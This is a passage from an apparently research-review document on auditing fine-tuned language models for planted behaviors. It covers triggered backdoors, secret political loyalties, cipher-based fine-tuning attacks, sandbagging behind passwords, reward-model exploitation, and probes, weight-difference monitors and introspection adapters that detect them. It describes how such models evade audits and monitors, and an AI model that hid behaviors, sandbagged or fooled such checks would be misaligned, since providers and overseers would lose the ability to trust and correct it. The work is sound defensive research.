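These results may help explain why extra tools sometimes hurt Egler and colleagues' agent too. Providers should test a new tool inside the complete audit before relying on it, and expect to repeat the test when they change the agent's instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri different background resources for audits of coding agents, and also found that what an auditor brings out can depend on the context it receives.

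Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so an investigator loses nothing by making 10 guesses. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama 70B model with no planted behavior, under an instruction that forbade the model to deny having a goal. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behavior only 8% of the time. More often it reported a goal that the model had made up, typically keeping users engaged. Under two other instructions, the auditor was right about half the time. A provider that audits mostly honest customers has to ask questions that a harmless model can answer truthfully without appearing to have a hidden behavior.

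### How much of a hint does the auditor need?

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how audits improve as the auditor learns more. They trained small and medium-sized Qwen models to encourage political violence and similar acts when the user already had extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. In test conversations that met both conditions, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. In other conversations, they behaved normally.

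Auditors told only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it with any of five standard questioning techniques. Telling them about the user's extreme views didn't help. When they were told which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model, though most success rates were far lower. Petri couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician's name and the user's extreme views.

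Even then, the auditor needed to compare the trained models with untrained ones. When its instructions included both conditions, Petri brought out the behavior in 40% to 50% of audits of the trained models, but the smallest untrained model also produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of audits. Without that comparison, an auditor could have flagged a harmless model. Providers can always make the comparison by running the same conversation on the base model.

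Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base doesn't remove the need for a hint, however. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods of doing this. Both found that one model had started giving harmful advice, but missed that another had learned to assume the user was a woman. For that second model, they instead reported shorter answers and occasional glitches, which were real differences but side effects of the training.

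The training file is the best source of hints. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of three mixed training sets for how concerning they were:

| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But two harmless conversations got the top rating in every sample, so a clean file of the same kind would probably have been flagged too. The ratings are more useful as leads for an auditing agent, which could recreate the conditions of the flagged conversations and check whether the fine-tuned model behaves differently from the base model.

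### Testing for a behavior without its trigger

Sometimes a provider can guess what a model might do but not what sets it off. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose training the suspect model a little further on blatant examples of the feared behavior, while updating only a small, random part of the weights. A model that already has the behavior in some contexts should need less training to show it everywhere. They compare the result with what the same training achieves without the restriction:

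R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a fraction p of the adjustable weights, and e(1) is the same measure after training all of them. A ratio e(p)/e(1) near 1 means that the restricted training was almost as effective as full training. The test works only for intermediate values of p, because no model learns anything if p is too small and every model learns the behavior if p is too large.

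Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. Ten standard questioning techniques couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls. After training on 5% of the weights, all five showed their hidden behavior more strongly than the controls did.

The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that made one open-weight Qwen model claim to have run code when it hadn't. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

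The examples don't have to match the behavior exactly. Kane and colleagues chose seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B that clearly showed their planted behavior, and trained them on related examples. For the model skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven models learned faster than the original Qwen3-14B when the team trained 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights.

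A fine-tuning provider already has what it needs to run this test. It can train the model, use the base model as a control, and use the training file to choose which behaviors to try. It would have to discard the test copies afterward because they are deliberately harmful. The main uncertainty is how often honest customers' models would also learn faster than the base model, perhaps because those customers work on a related subject. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

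## What do the model's weights and activations reveal?

An auditor that questions a model can report a hidden behavior only after eliciting it, and it usually needs a hint to do that. A provider can also look inside the model, because it has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and can record the activations each version computes while reading the same text. Whatever the model learned must show up somewhere in the weights or activations, even if no test question exposes it. But harmless fine-tuning changes them too, so finding a change is much easier than deciding whether it is harmful.

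| Method | Models tested | Did the tester know what to look for? | Did the fine-tunes resemble customer jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Llama-3.1-70B | Yes, from labeled examples of encoded attacks | The benign ones partly did |
| Activation differences | 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | No | No, except for three extra models that left little trace |
| Weight differences | Models with triggers, in nine setups, and six others | No, but the trigger had to appear in the text | No |
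| Feature comparison | GPT-4o, and later four open-weight models | Yes, for the most part | No |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Yes in some tests, no in others | No |

All these methods can fail if an adversary edits the weights directly, which a customer who supplies only training data cannot do.

### Probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a vector h, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these vectors to detect one property. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

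p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe sets w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, trained a probe to recognize harmful requests in encoded attacks. They recorded activations at layer 32 for the last token of each request, and pooled examples from many fine-tuned models so that the probe would learn a pattern common to all of them. Their benchmark contains seven working encoded attacks on Llama-3.1-70B and six benign fine-tunes, plus 57 small ones that each cover one exam subject. The benign fine-tunes used public datasets of conversations, protein questions and another model's answers, which are closer to real customer work than the data in most research in this area.

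They kept three encodings out of the probe's training. Two were new variants of familiar types, and one was of a new type. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each monitor caught:

| Monitor | Four encodings used to train the probe | New scrambled variant | New verse-like variant | New type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| A separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
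| The fine-tuned model, judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The paper's accuracy of "over 99%" is an average, and not every encoding reached it. Claude, with no labeled training examples, did better than the probe on two of the three new encodings, although its instructions told it to watch for coded messages. The probe did better on text that passes for ordinary English, where a reader has little reason to be suspicious.

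The probe also has to be trained on attacks similar to the ones it should detect. When the team trained it only on plain-text requests, it did poorly on encoded ones. Adding one type of encoding to the training data improved it dramatically, and each further type helped a little more. A provider would therefore have to build some attacks of its own before training a useful probe, and would still be unprepared for a very different attack. The team did not train the probe on attacks like those of Davies and colleagues, which use only harmless replies, and left testing it on them for later.

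It's also unclear what the probe detects. The team sent only harmful requests to the models trained on encoded attacks, so a probe that responded to any encoded text, harmful or not, would have scored just as well on those models. Such a probe could wrongly flag an honest customer whose data uses an unusual format.

Youstra and colleagues designed the probe to monitor requests after deployment, but a provider could also use it earlier by running the customer's training prompts through the fine-tuned model. The probe wouldn't need to classify every prompt correctly. If it caught 97% of harmful encoded requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would flag about 970 of 1,000 prompts from an encoded attack and about 10 of 1,000 from a typical honest job.

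Activations contain more evidence of harmful requests than a single probe uses. The team fitted a probe, removed the part of every activation along its direction w, and fitted another probe to what remained. They repeated this 500 times. The first 100 probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and the signal lasted until about the 300th. A provider could therefore run several independent probes, so that an attacker who suppressed one would still have to evade the others, but the team didn't test the probes against attackers who adapt to them.

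They also tried to show that these directions cause harmful behavior. They used *steering*, which here meant adding multiples of w to the model's activations as it generated text. Strong steering made the original model answer a hacking question that it would otherwise refuse. But in the published examples this happened whether they added or subtracted w, so strong steering in any direction may simply disrupt refusals.

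### Activation differences

A probe detects only the property that someone trained it to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for any change at all. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts, mostly unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at the middle layer:

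δⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model)

Here j is the token's position. Averaging mostly cancels out changes that depend on a particular text, which leaves whatever the fine-tuned model adds regardless of its input. This step takes little compute, since each model processes only about 50,000 tokens.

To interpret δ, the team inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ during unrelated conversations. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments". When the team asked the steered model for a joke, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

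The team then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what each of 33 models had learned. Most of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included six trained on bad advice and six trained to play a word-guessing game. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
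|---|---|---|
| Results from δ, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Results from δ, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No results from δ, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually means that the agent found the topic of the training data, which a provider already knows from the training file. The agent learned less about harm. From δ alone, it reliably noticed bad training data or odd behavior in three of the six models trained on bad advice.

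The method is more useful when the training data doesn't show what the model learned. One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an example of subliminal learning. The words predicted from δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions. Egler and colleagues' auditor, which could read the number lists but not the activations, did worst on this type of attack. This result comes from only one model with a harmless trait, but it suggests that a provider should check activations when a training file looks meaningless.

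#### Mixing in ordinary data

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning toward that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the base model's values:

h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

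The altered models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation suggests.

Ordinary training data should then weaken the trace. When the team added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, even the smallest addition weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average score never exceeded 2 out of 5. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents, steering with δ produced almost nothing that resembled the fine-tuning documents.

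The added text also made some models learn the false facts less well. With the smallest amount of added text, Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace and much of the false belief, but the other two models retained more of the false facts. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data weakened the trace without removing it, and the misaligned behavior persisted, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a model is safe.

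Real customer jobs may leave weak traces anyway. The team found no clear trace of the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. They found almost no trace in three models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food and remote-sensing images, though the agent could still sometimes work out the subject. Narrow customer jobs, such as teaching a model one company's style, may fall in between.

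When a customer fine-tunes a model in several steps, a provider can probably still identify the effects of a narrow fine-tuning job by comparing the latest model with the original base model. The team compared ten models trained on false facts with versions from before chat training, so that δ included both chat training and the training on false facts. The agent still did about as well.

### Weight differences

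A trigger that rarely appears in ordinary text has little effect on an average over ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start with the weights instead, because training has to store the triggered behavior there. They subtract each of the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned version and split the result into simple parts:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

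This is a *singular value decomposition*. When an activation a enters the matrix, each part adds σᵢ(vᵢ·a) to the output in the direction uᵢ. The parts with the largest σ change the output most, so Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. A LoRA adapter whose two thin matrices have 16 columns and 16 rows respectively produces at most 16 such parts, so the top 20 would cover the whole change.

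They then monitor how closely the model's activations line up with each direction, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, u) = a·u / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The monitor records the lowest and highest values that ordinary conversations produce along each direction. If any token in a new conversation has a value outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens that range to include the value. A provider can use the monitor without knowing the trigger or what it does.

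False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the latest has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so by this formula, guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 conversations. The real rate can fall faster, because one strange conversation often sets new highs or lows in several directions at once.

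The results for models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present were:

| How the models were fine-tuned | Trigger setups | Triggered conversations flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% in four setups, 66.7% in one | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Training all the weights | 3 | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

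Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% result to trigger words that also appear in ordinary chats, which had already widened the monitor's normal range. A repeat of the test with other trigger words gave a much better result. The monitor can also widen its range to include a trigger after raising an alarm for it, and may then not flag that trigger again, so the provider has to investigate the first alarm.

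Before deployment, the monitor can flag something only if the provider's test text contains the trigger. The customer's training file does contain it, so a provider could set the normal ranges with ordinary chats, run the training prompts through the fine-tuned model, and see which ones stand out. Zhong and Raghunathan assume the tester has no training data, so they didn't try this. An honest law firm's contracts might stand out too, since fine-tuning did change how the model handles contracts. The false positive rates in the table come from general conversations, and rates could be much higher on the specialized work a customer trained the model to do.

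The directions can also reveal behavior that nobody was looking for. The researchers ran a million conversations through three publicly released chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Twenty-six of Qwen 2.5's directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two.

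However, the method can also miss things. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the data used to fine-tune OLMo, one of the three models, but none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that the political content may not have changed the model's behavior. A provider that finds no suspicious directions has only weak evidence that the model has no hidden harmful behavior.

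### Feature comparison

A direction in the weights doesn't come with a label, so someone has to work out what it represents. A *sparse autoencoder* makes this easier. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a very large set:

a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction v and an activation strength f, which is zero for most features on any given text. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

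OpenAI researchers used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study why narrow bad training makes a model behave badly in general. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the same 44 questions and measured the average change in each feature.
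2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the models with each candidate. A feature that causes the behavior should make the original model misbehave when they strengthen it, and make the fine-tuned model behave better when they weaken it. They focused on the ten with the strongest effects.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

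The most important feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

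The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. In mixtures of good and bad data, the feature had already risen substantially with only 5% bad examples, when the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Some of the models that appeared aligned may have been misaligned only in particular contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues later found with similar mixtures.

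The researchers knew what behavior they were looking for and had questions that brought it out, but a provider often has neither advantage. When they also tried the first two steps using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. A provider could have a person or a model read the labels of those 100 features, but couldn't do the third step without some idea of what behavior to measure.

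All the fine-tuning in the main experiments was brief and used synthetic data with obvious or subtle mistakes. Honest customers fine-tune models for more varied purposes. A game studio that trains a model to write villains, or a magazine that trains one to write satire, might strengthen these same features for good reasons. A provider would have to measure how much these features strengthen in ordinary jobs before it could choose a threshold. Even with a threshold, it should check whether the character appears outside the customer's intended use.

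Work from the second half of 2026 suggests that the approach isn't limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters used to bypass safeguards, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. A provider could check for both changes. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

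A provider may not need a misaligned model to prepare such a check. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. It also argues for comparing their effects with those of an equal number of random directions. Without this control, a researcher could mistake the general effects of disturbing a model for evidence about a particular persona.

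### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It lets an investigator ask in plain English, for example, what secret the model is keeping. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles by training LoRA adapters on copies of the models they wanted to study. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the oracle adds an activation vᵢ from the suspect model at each one:

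h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The formula keeps the direction of vᵢ but scales its length to match that of hᵢ, so activations from different sources have a similar effect.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. In each, an oracle used a model's activations to answer a question about the model's instructions, classify text, or predict the words before or after a passage. None of these activations came from a fine-tuned model, so a provider would need only one oracle per base model and could apply it to every customer's version. Training took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

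In one test, the suspect models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the models followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. However, the investigators had to know what kind of secret to ask about. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

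The test closest to a provider's problem used six models that had learned bad financial, medical or sports advice. Half of their training data was ordinary conversation. The oracle received the activation differences between each fine-tuned model and its base, with a general request to describe the text. An agent then used the oracle's answers to guess what the model had learned. The guesses received an average grade of 2 out of 5, about the same as with Minder and colleagues' method. The agent could identify the topic but could not tell that something was wrong with the advice. Only one of the six models was misaligned outside its topic, so higher grades may not have been possible for the other five. Unlike the earlier method, the oracle needed no adjustment for each model.

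*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations, in which case it reveals nothing that reading the text wouldn't. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models answered questions about the person correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So some of the information did come from what the models had learned, but most answers were still wrong.

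Wrong answers are a particular problem because these oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often guess. Also, every model in the secret-keeping and bad-advice tests had something to find. If a provider asks what an honest customer's model is hiding, the oracle may give a confident answer even though the model is hiding nothing. The provider could ask the same question about the base model and several benign fine-tunes, and treat an answer that differs from the others as a lead for the auditing agent to test.

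## Can a fine-tuned model report what it has learned?

A provider could ask the fine-tuned model about itself instead of training an oracle to interpret its activations. This takes almost no compute, and an auditor could use a good answer to decide what to test. But the model may be unable to describe what it has learned, or may deny it, particularly if a customer has trained it to. Researchers have tried to overcome both problems with extra training.

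### Asking without extra training

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behavior that their training examples showed but never described. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky choices. When asked how they choose between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another of their examples, a model trained on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure."

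A model's answers about itself can also track changes in its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made GPT-4.1 models misaligned and then reversed the misalignment with further training. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did. A provider could make the same comparison by asking the base model and the fine-tuned model identical questions.

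Models are much worse at predicting their own ordinary behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations and compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seemed to be using general knowledge of AI systems, and a provider can't use that to learn how one customer's model differs from the rest.

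The successful experiments used narrow training that pushed a model strongly in one direction, which may explain the difference. Even then, a model may not disclose what it learned. The AuditBench models trained on example conversations seldom did, even before they were trained not to confess.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make models more honest in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They call this *self-report fine-tuning*.

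They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second goal, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the goal confidential. Afterward they asked whether it had hidden goals. They scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of admissions that were true:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

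The original model always denied having a hidden goal, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden goal at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the hidden goal's details, depending on the task.

For a fine-tuning provider, the main limitation is that the secret goals were written in the model's prompt, so the model only had to disclose what it could already read. A behavior learned from thousands of examples isn't in the prompt, and Li and colleagues warn that a model might learn to pursue a goal without being able to describe it.

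As a side effect, the training made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request. The original model followed the system instruction in 72% of these conflicts, and the trained model in 61%. A provider should therefore use this method only on a test copy of the customer's model. It should also choose its questions carefully, because asking about hidden goals worked better than asking whether the model was causing harm.

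### Training on models with known secrets

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own fine-tuning, using cases where they know the right answer. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which brought up a particular topic only when a prompt contained a three-digit code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these. The goal was for any of these models, with the adapter added, to answer correctly when asked what topic it had been trained on.

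On the 100 held-out fine-tunes, Qwen3-4B's answers with the adapter received an average grade of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the models were asked directly without it and 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers. The adapter did almost as well on a type of trigger that was not in its training data.

However, the adapter learned to report only the kind of thing it had practiced on. The team trained a second adapter to summarize news stories that models had learned. Each adapter scored about 1.2 on the other's task, close to the minimum of 1. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that models' internal representations of this self-knowledge were specific to one domain, which may partly explain the low scores.

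An adapter trained to name the trigger instead of the topic failed on all 100 test cases with each of five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder. A model can recognize a trigger without being able to produce it, much as a computer can check a password without storing it. A provider can instead look for the trigger in the customer's training file, and a report of what the model does could help an auditor find the examples that taught that behavior.

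### How an introspection adapter works

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this approach to larger models and a wider range of behaviors. An *introspection adapter* is a LoRA adapter trained to make fine-tuned models describe the behaviors they have learned. The team built a pool of 682 models with known behaviors, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Type of behavior | Models | Example |
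|---|---|---|
| Hidden abilities | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only when given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Behavior behind a trigger | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Harmful behavior among distracting quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Simple decision rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
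| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |

The team then trained one adapter across many of these models. Let M be the base model, Δᵢ the weights that gave model i its behavior, and A the introspection adapter. For a question x about the model's behavior and a correct description y, the first stage of training minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

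E averages over models and questions, and the loss falls as the correct descriptions become more likely. Training changes only A. The same adapter has to produce different answers for different models, often to the same question, so it can't succeed by memorizing a single answer and has to use Δᵢ. It can also lower the loss by learning which answers are common, which may be why it later attributes common behaviors to models that don't have them.

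The second stage is meant to reduce such invented reports. The team set aside 10% of the training models, collected the adapter's answers about them, and had another model grade each answer's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs of answers, in which the better answer y⁺ scored at least 7 and the worse answer y⁻ scored at least 2 points lower. Some pairs used the true description as y⁺ and a description of an unrelated behavior as y⁻. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose standard loss is

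L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability under the adapter being trained, and p₀ is the probability after the first stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training responds to each pair. The loss falls when the accurate answer gains probability relative to the invented one.

This second stage substantially increased the share of answers that correctly described a model's behavior. Shenoy and colleagues think it works by suppressing invented reports. But their main measure counts only correct reports from models that have a behavior to report, so it doesn't show how often an adapter causes a harmless model to report harmful behavior, before or after this stage.

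### Results on hidden behaviors and encoded attacks

The team gave the adapter to AuditBench's investigator agent, which identified the hidden behavior in 59% of audits. They reported 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for an activation oracle, the best tool that used the model's internals. But the version of the AuditBench paper by Sheshadri and colleagues that gives full results for each tool reports 58.0% for the best one, so the adapter's real lead may be very small. The adapter is still much simpler to use, because the 58.0% tool needed a second model to write its prompts.

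Encoded attacks are closer to what a provider has to detect. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests in code while behaving normally in plain text. None of the models used to train the adapter had learned anything similar. Shenoy and colleagues collected 100 self-reports from each of the nine models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense them into the five behaviors most likely to be real. They repeated the condensing step five times per model and counted a run as a success if any of its five guesses was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

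That figure can't be compared with the similar 56.2% detection rate that Egler and colleagues' auditing agent achieved at a 1% false positive rate, because Shenoy and colleagues tested no benign models in this experiment and so couldn't measure false positives. If each of the five guesses about a benign model had an independent 10% chance of mentioning weakened refusals, about 41% of benign models would get at least one such guess. A provider that acted on a single such guess would block many honest customers.

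The correct reports were also incomplete. They described the loss of refusals but never mentioned a code, probably because the names of the codes had appeared only in users' messages during training. An auditor that tested such a report with plain requests would see the model refuse and might wrongly dismiss the report. The auditor would need the training file to know which format to try.

Another test used a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated scoring system. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 related behaviors, compared with 2 without the adapter. The model never reported their shared goal of getting a high score. A provider that receives several odd but minor reports about one model should therefore look for a common cause.

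### The UK audit of models that hide abilities

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability on a test. It matters to providers that test how dangerous a model's abilities are to decide which safeguards it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations, describes a contest that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

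One team built five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models.

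The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. A deception probe correctly flagged one of them on many tests, but it also flagged benign models because of the distracting habits. This is discouraging for providers, because an honest customer's model may also have many unusual habits.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers and helped the auditors find the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than proving it was there. A provider could train a test copy this way before measuring a model's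 dangerous abilities.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter, whose training had included models with hidden abilities, on the two sandbaggers. The sandbaggers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which have other planted behaviors. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had already found one sandbagger with a probe and the other through training, so Shenoy and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a signal "where existing methods found none."

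The details were usually wrong. A typical report had the right structure, such as doing badly on one subject without a password, but named a subject from the adapter's own training examples. Two sandbaggers are also too few to show how much the rate varies between models. Shenoy and colleagues had no benign Llama 70B models to compare them with, so a provider shouldn't treat 15.8% as the false positive rate for honest customers.

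### Invented behaviors

Shenoy and colleagues identify a high rate of false reports as a major limitation. When they added the adapter to a model with none of the trained behaviors, the model still tended to report behaviors from the adapter's training set. This was especially clear with the unmodified base model. An honest customer's model could likewise report that it downplays fire risks when it does not.

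The adapter's training probably contributes to this, because every model in its training pool had a planted behavior, so "nothing unusual" was never the correct answer. Shenoy and colleagues suggest improving the second stage of training, calibrating the adapter's confidence, or teaching it to abstain when it has nothing to report. In one experiment, they also trained an adapter to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a specific behavior, and it was more than 90% accurate. A provider could use such questions to check claims from the open-ended answers.

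Adding harmless models to the training pool might reduce false reports of harm, but could also make the adapter miss harmful behavior. When the pool included the 100 models with harmless roles, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many similar harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harm. They suggest using more types of behavior, with fewer models of each.

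A simpler precaution, which also suits activation oracles, is to compare a model's claims with those of the base model and many benign fine-tunes. If 20% of benign models claim to give bad safety advice, the same claim from a new model is weak evidence that it does.

To prepare an adapter, the provider has to train hundreds of models for each base model it offers. Shenoy and colleagues kept their full AuditBench performance with only 40% of their training models, which would reduce this work considerably. Once the adapter exists, using it on a new job requires only about a hundred short answers and a model to summarize them.

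Providers also have to decide which types of behavior to include in the adapter's training pool. With Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of types from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on new behaviors of those types from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate reached only 10.0% with five types and then stopped improving. A provider worried about encoded attacks should therefore include some in the pool instead of relying on the adapter to generalize to them.

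### Unintended changes in safety

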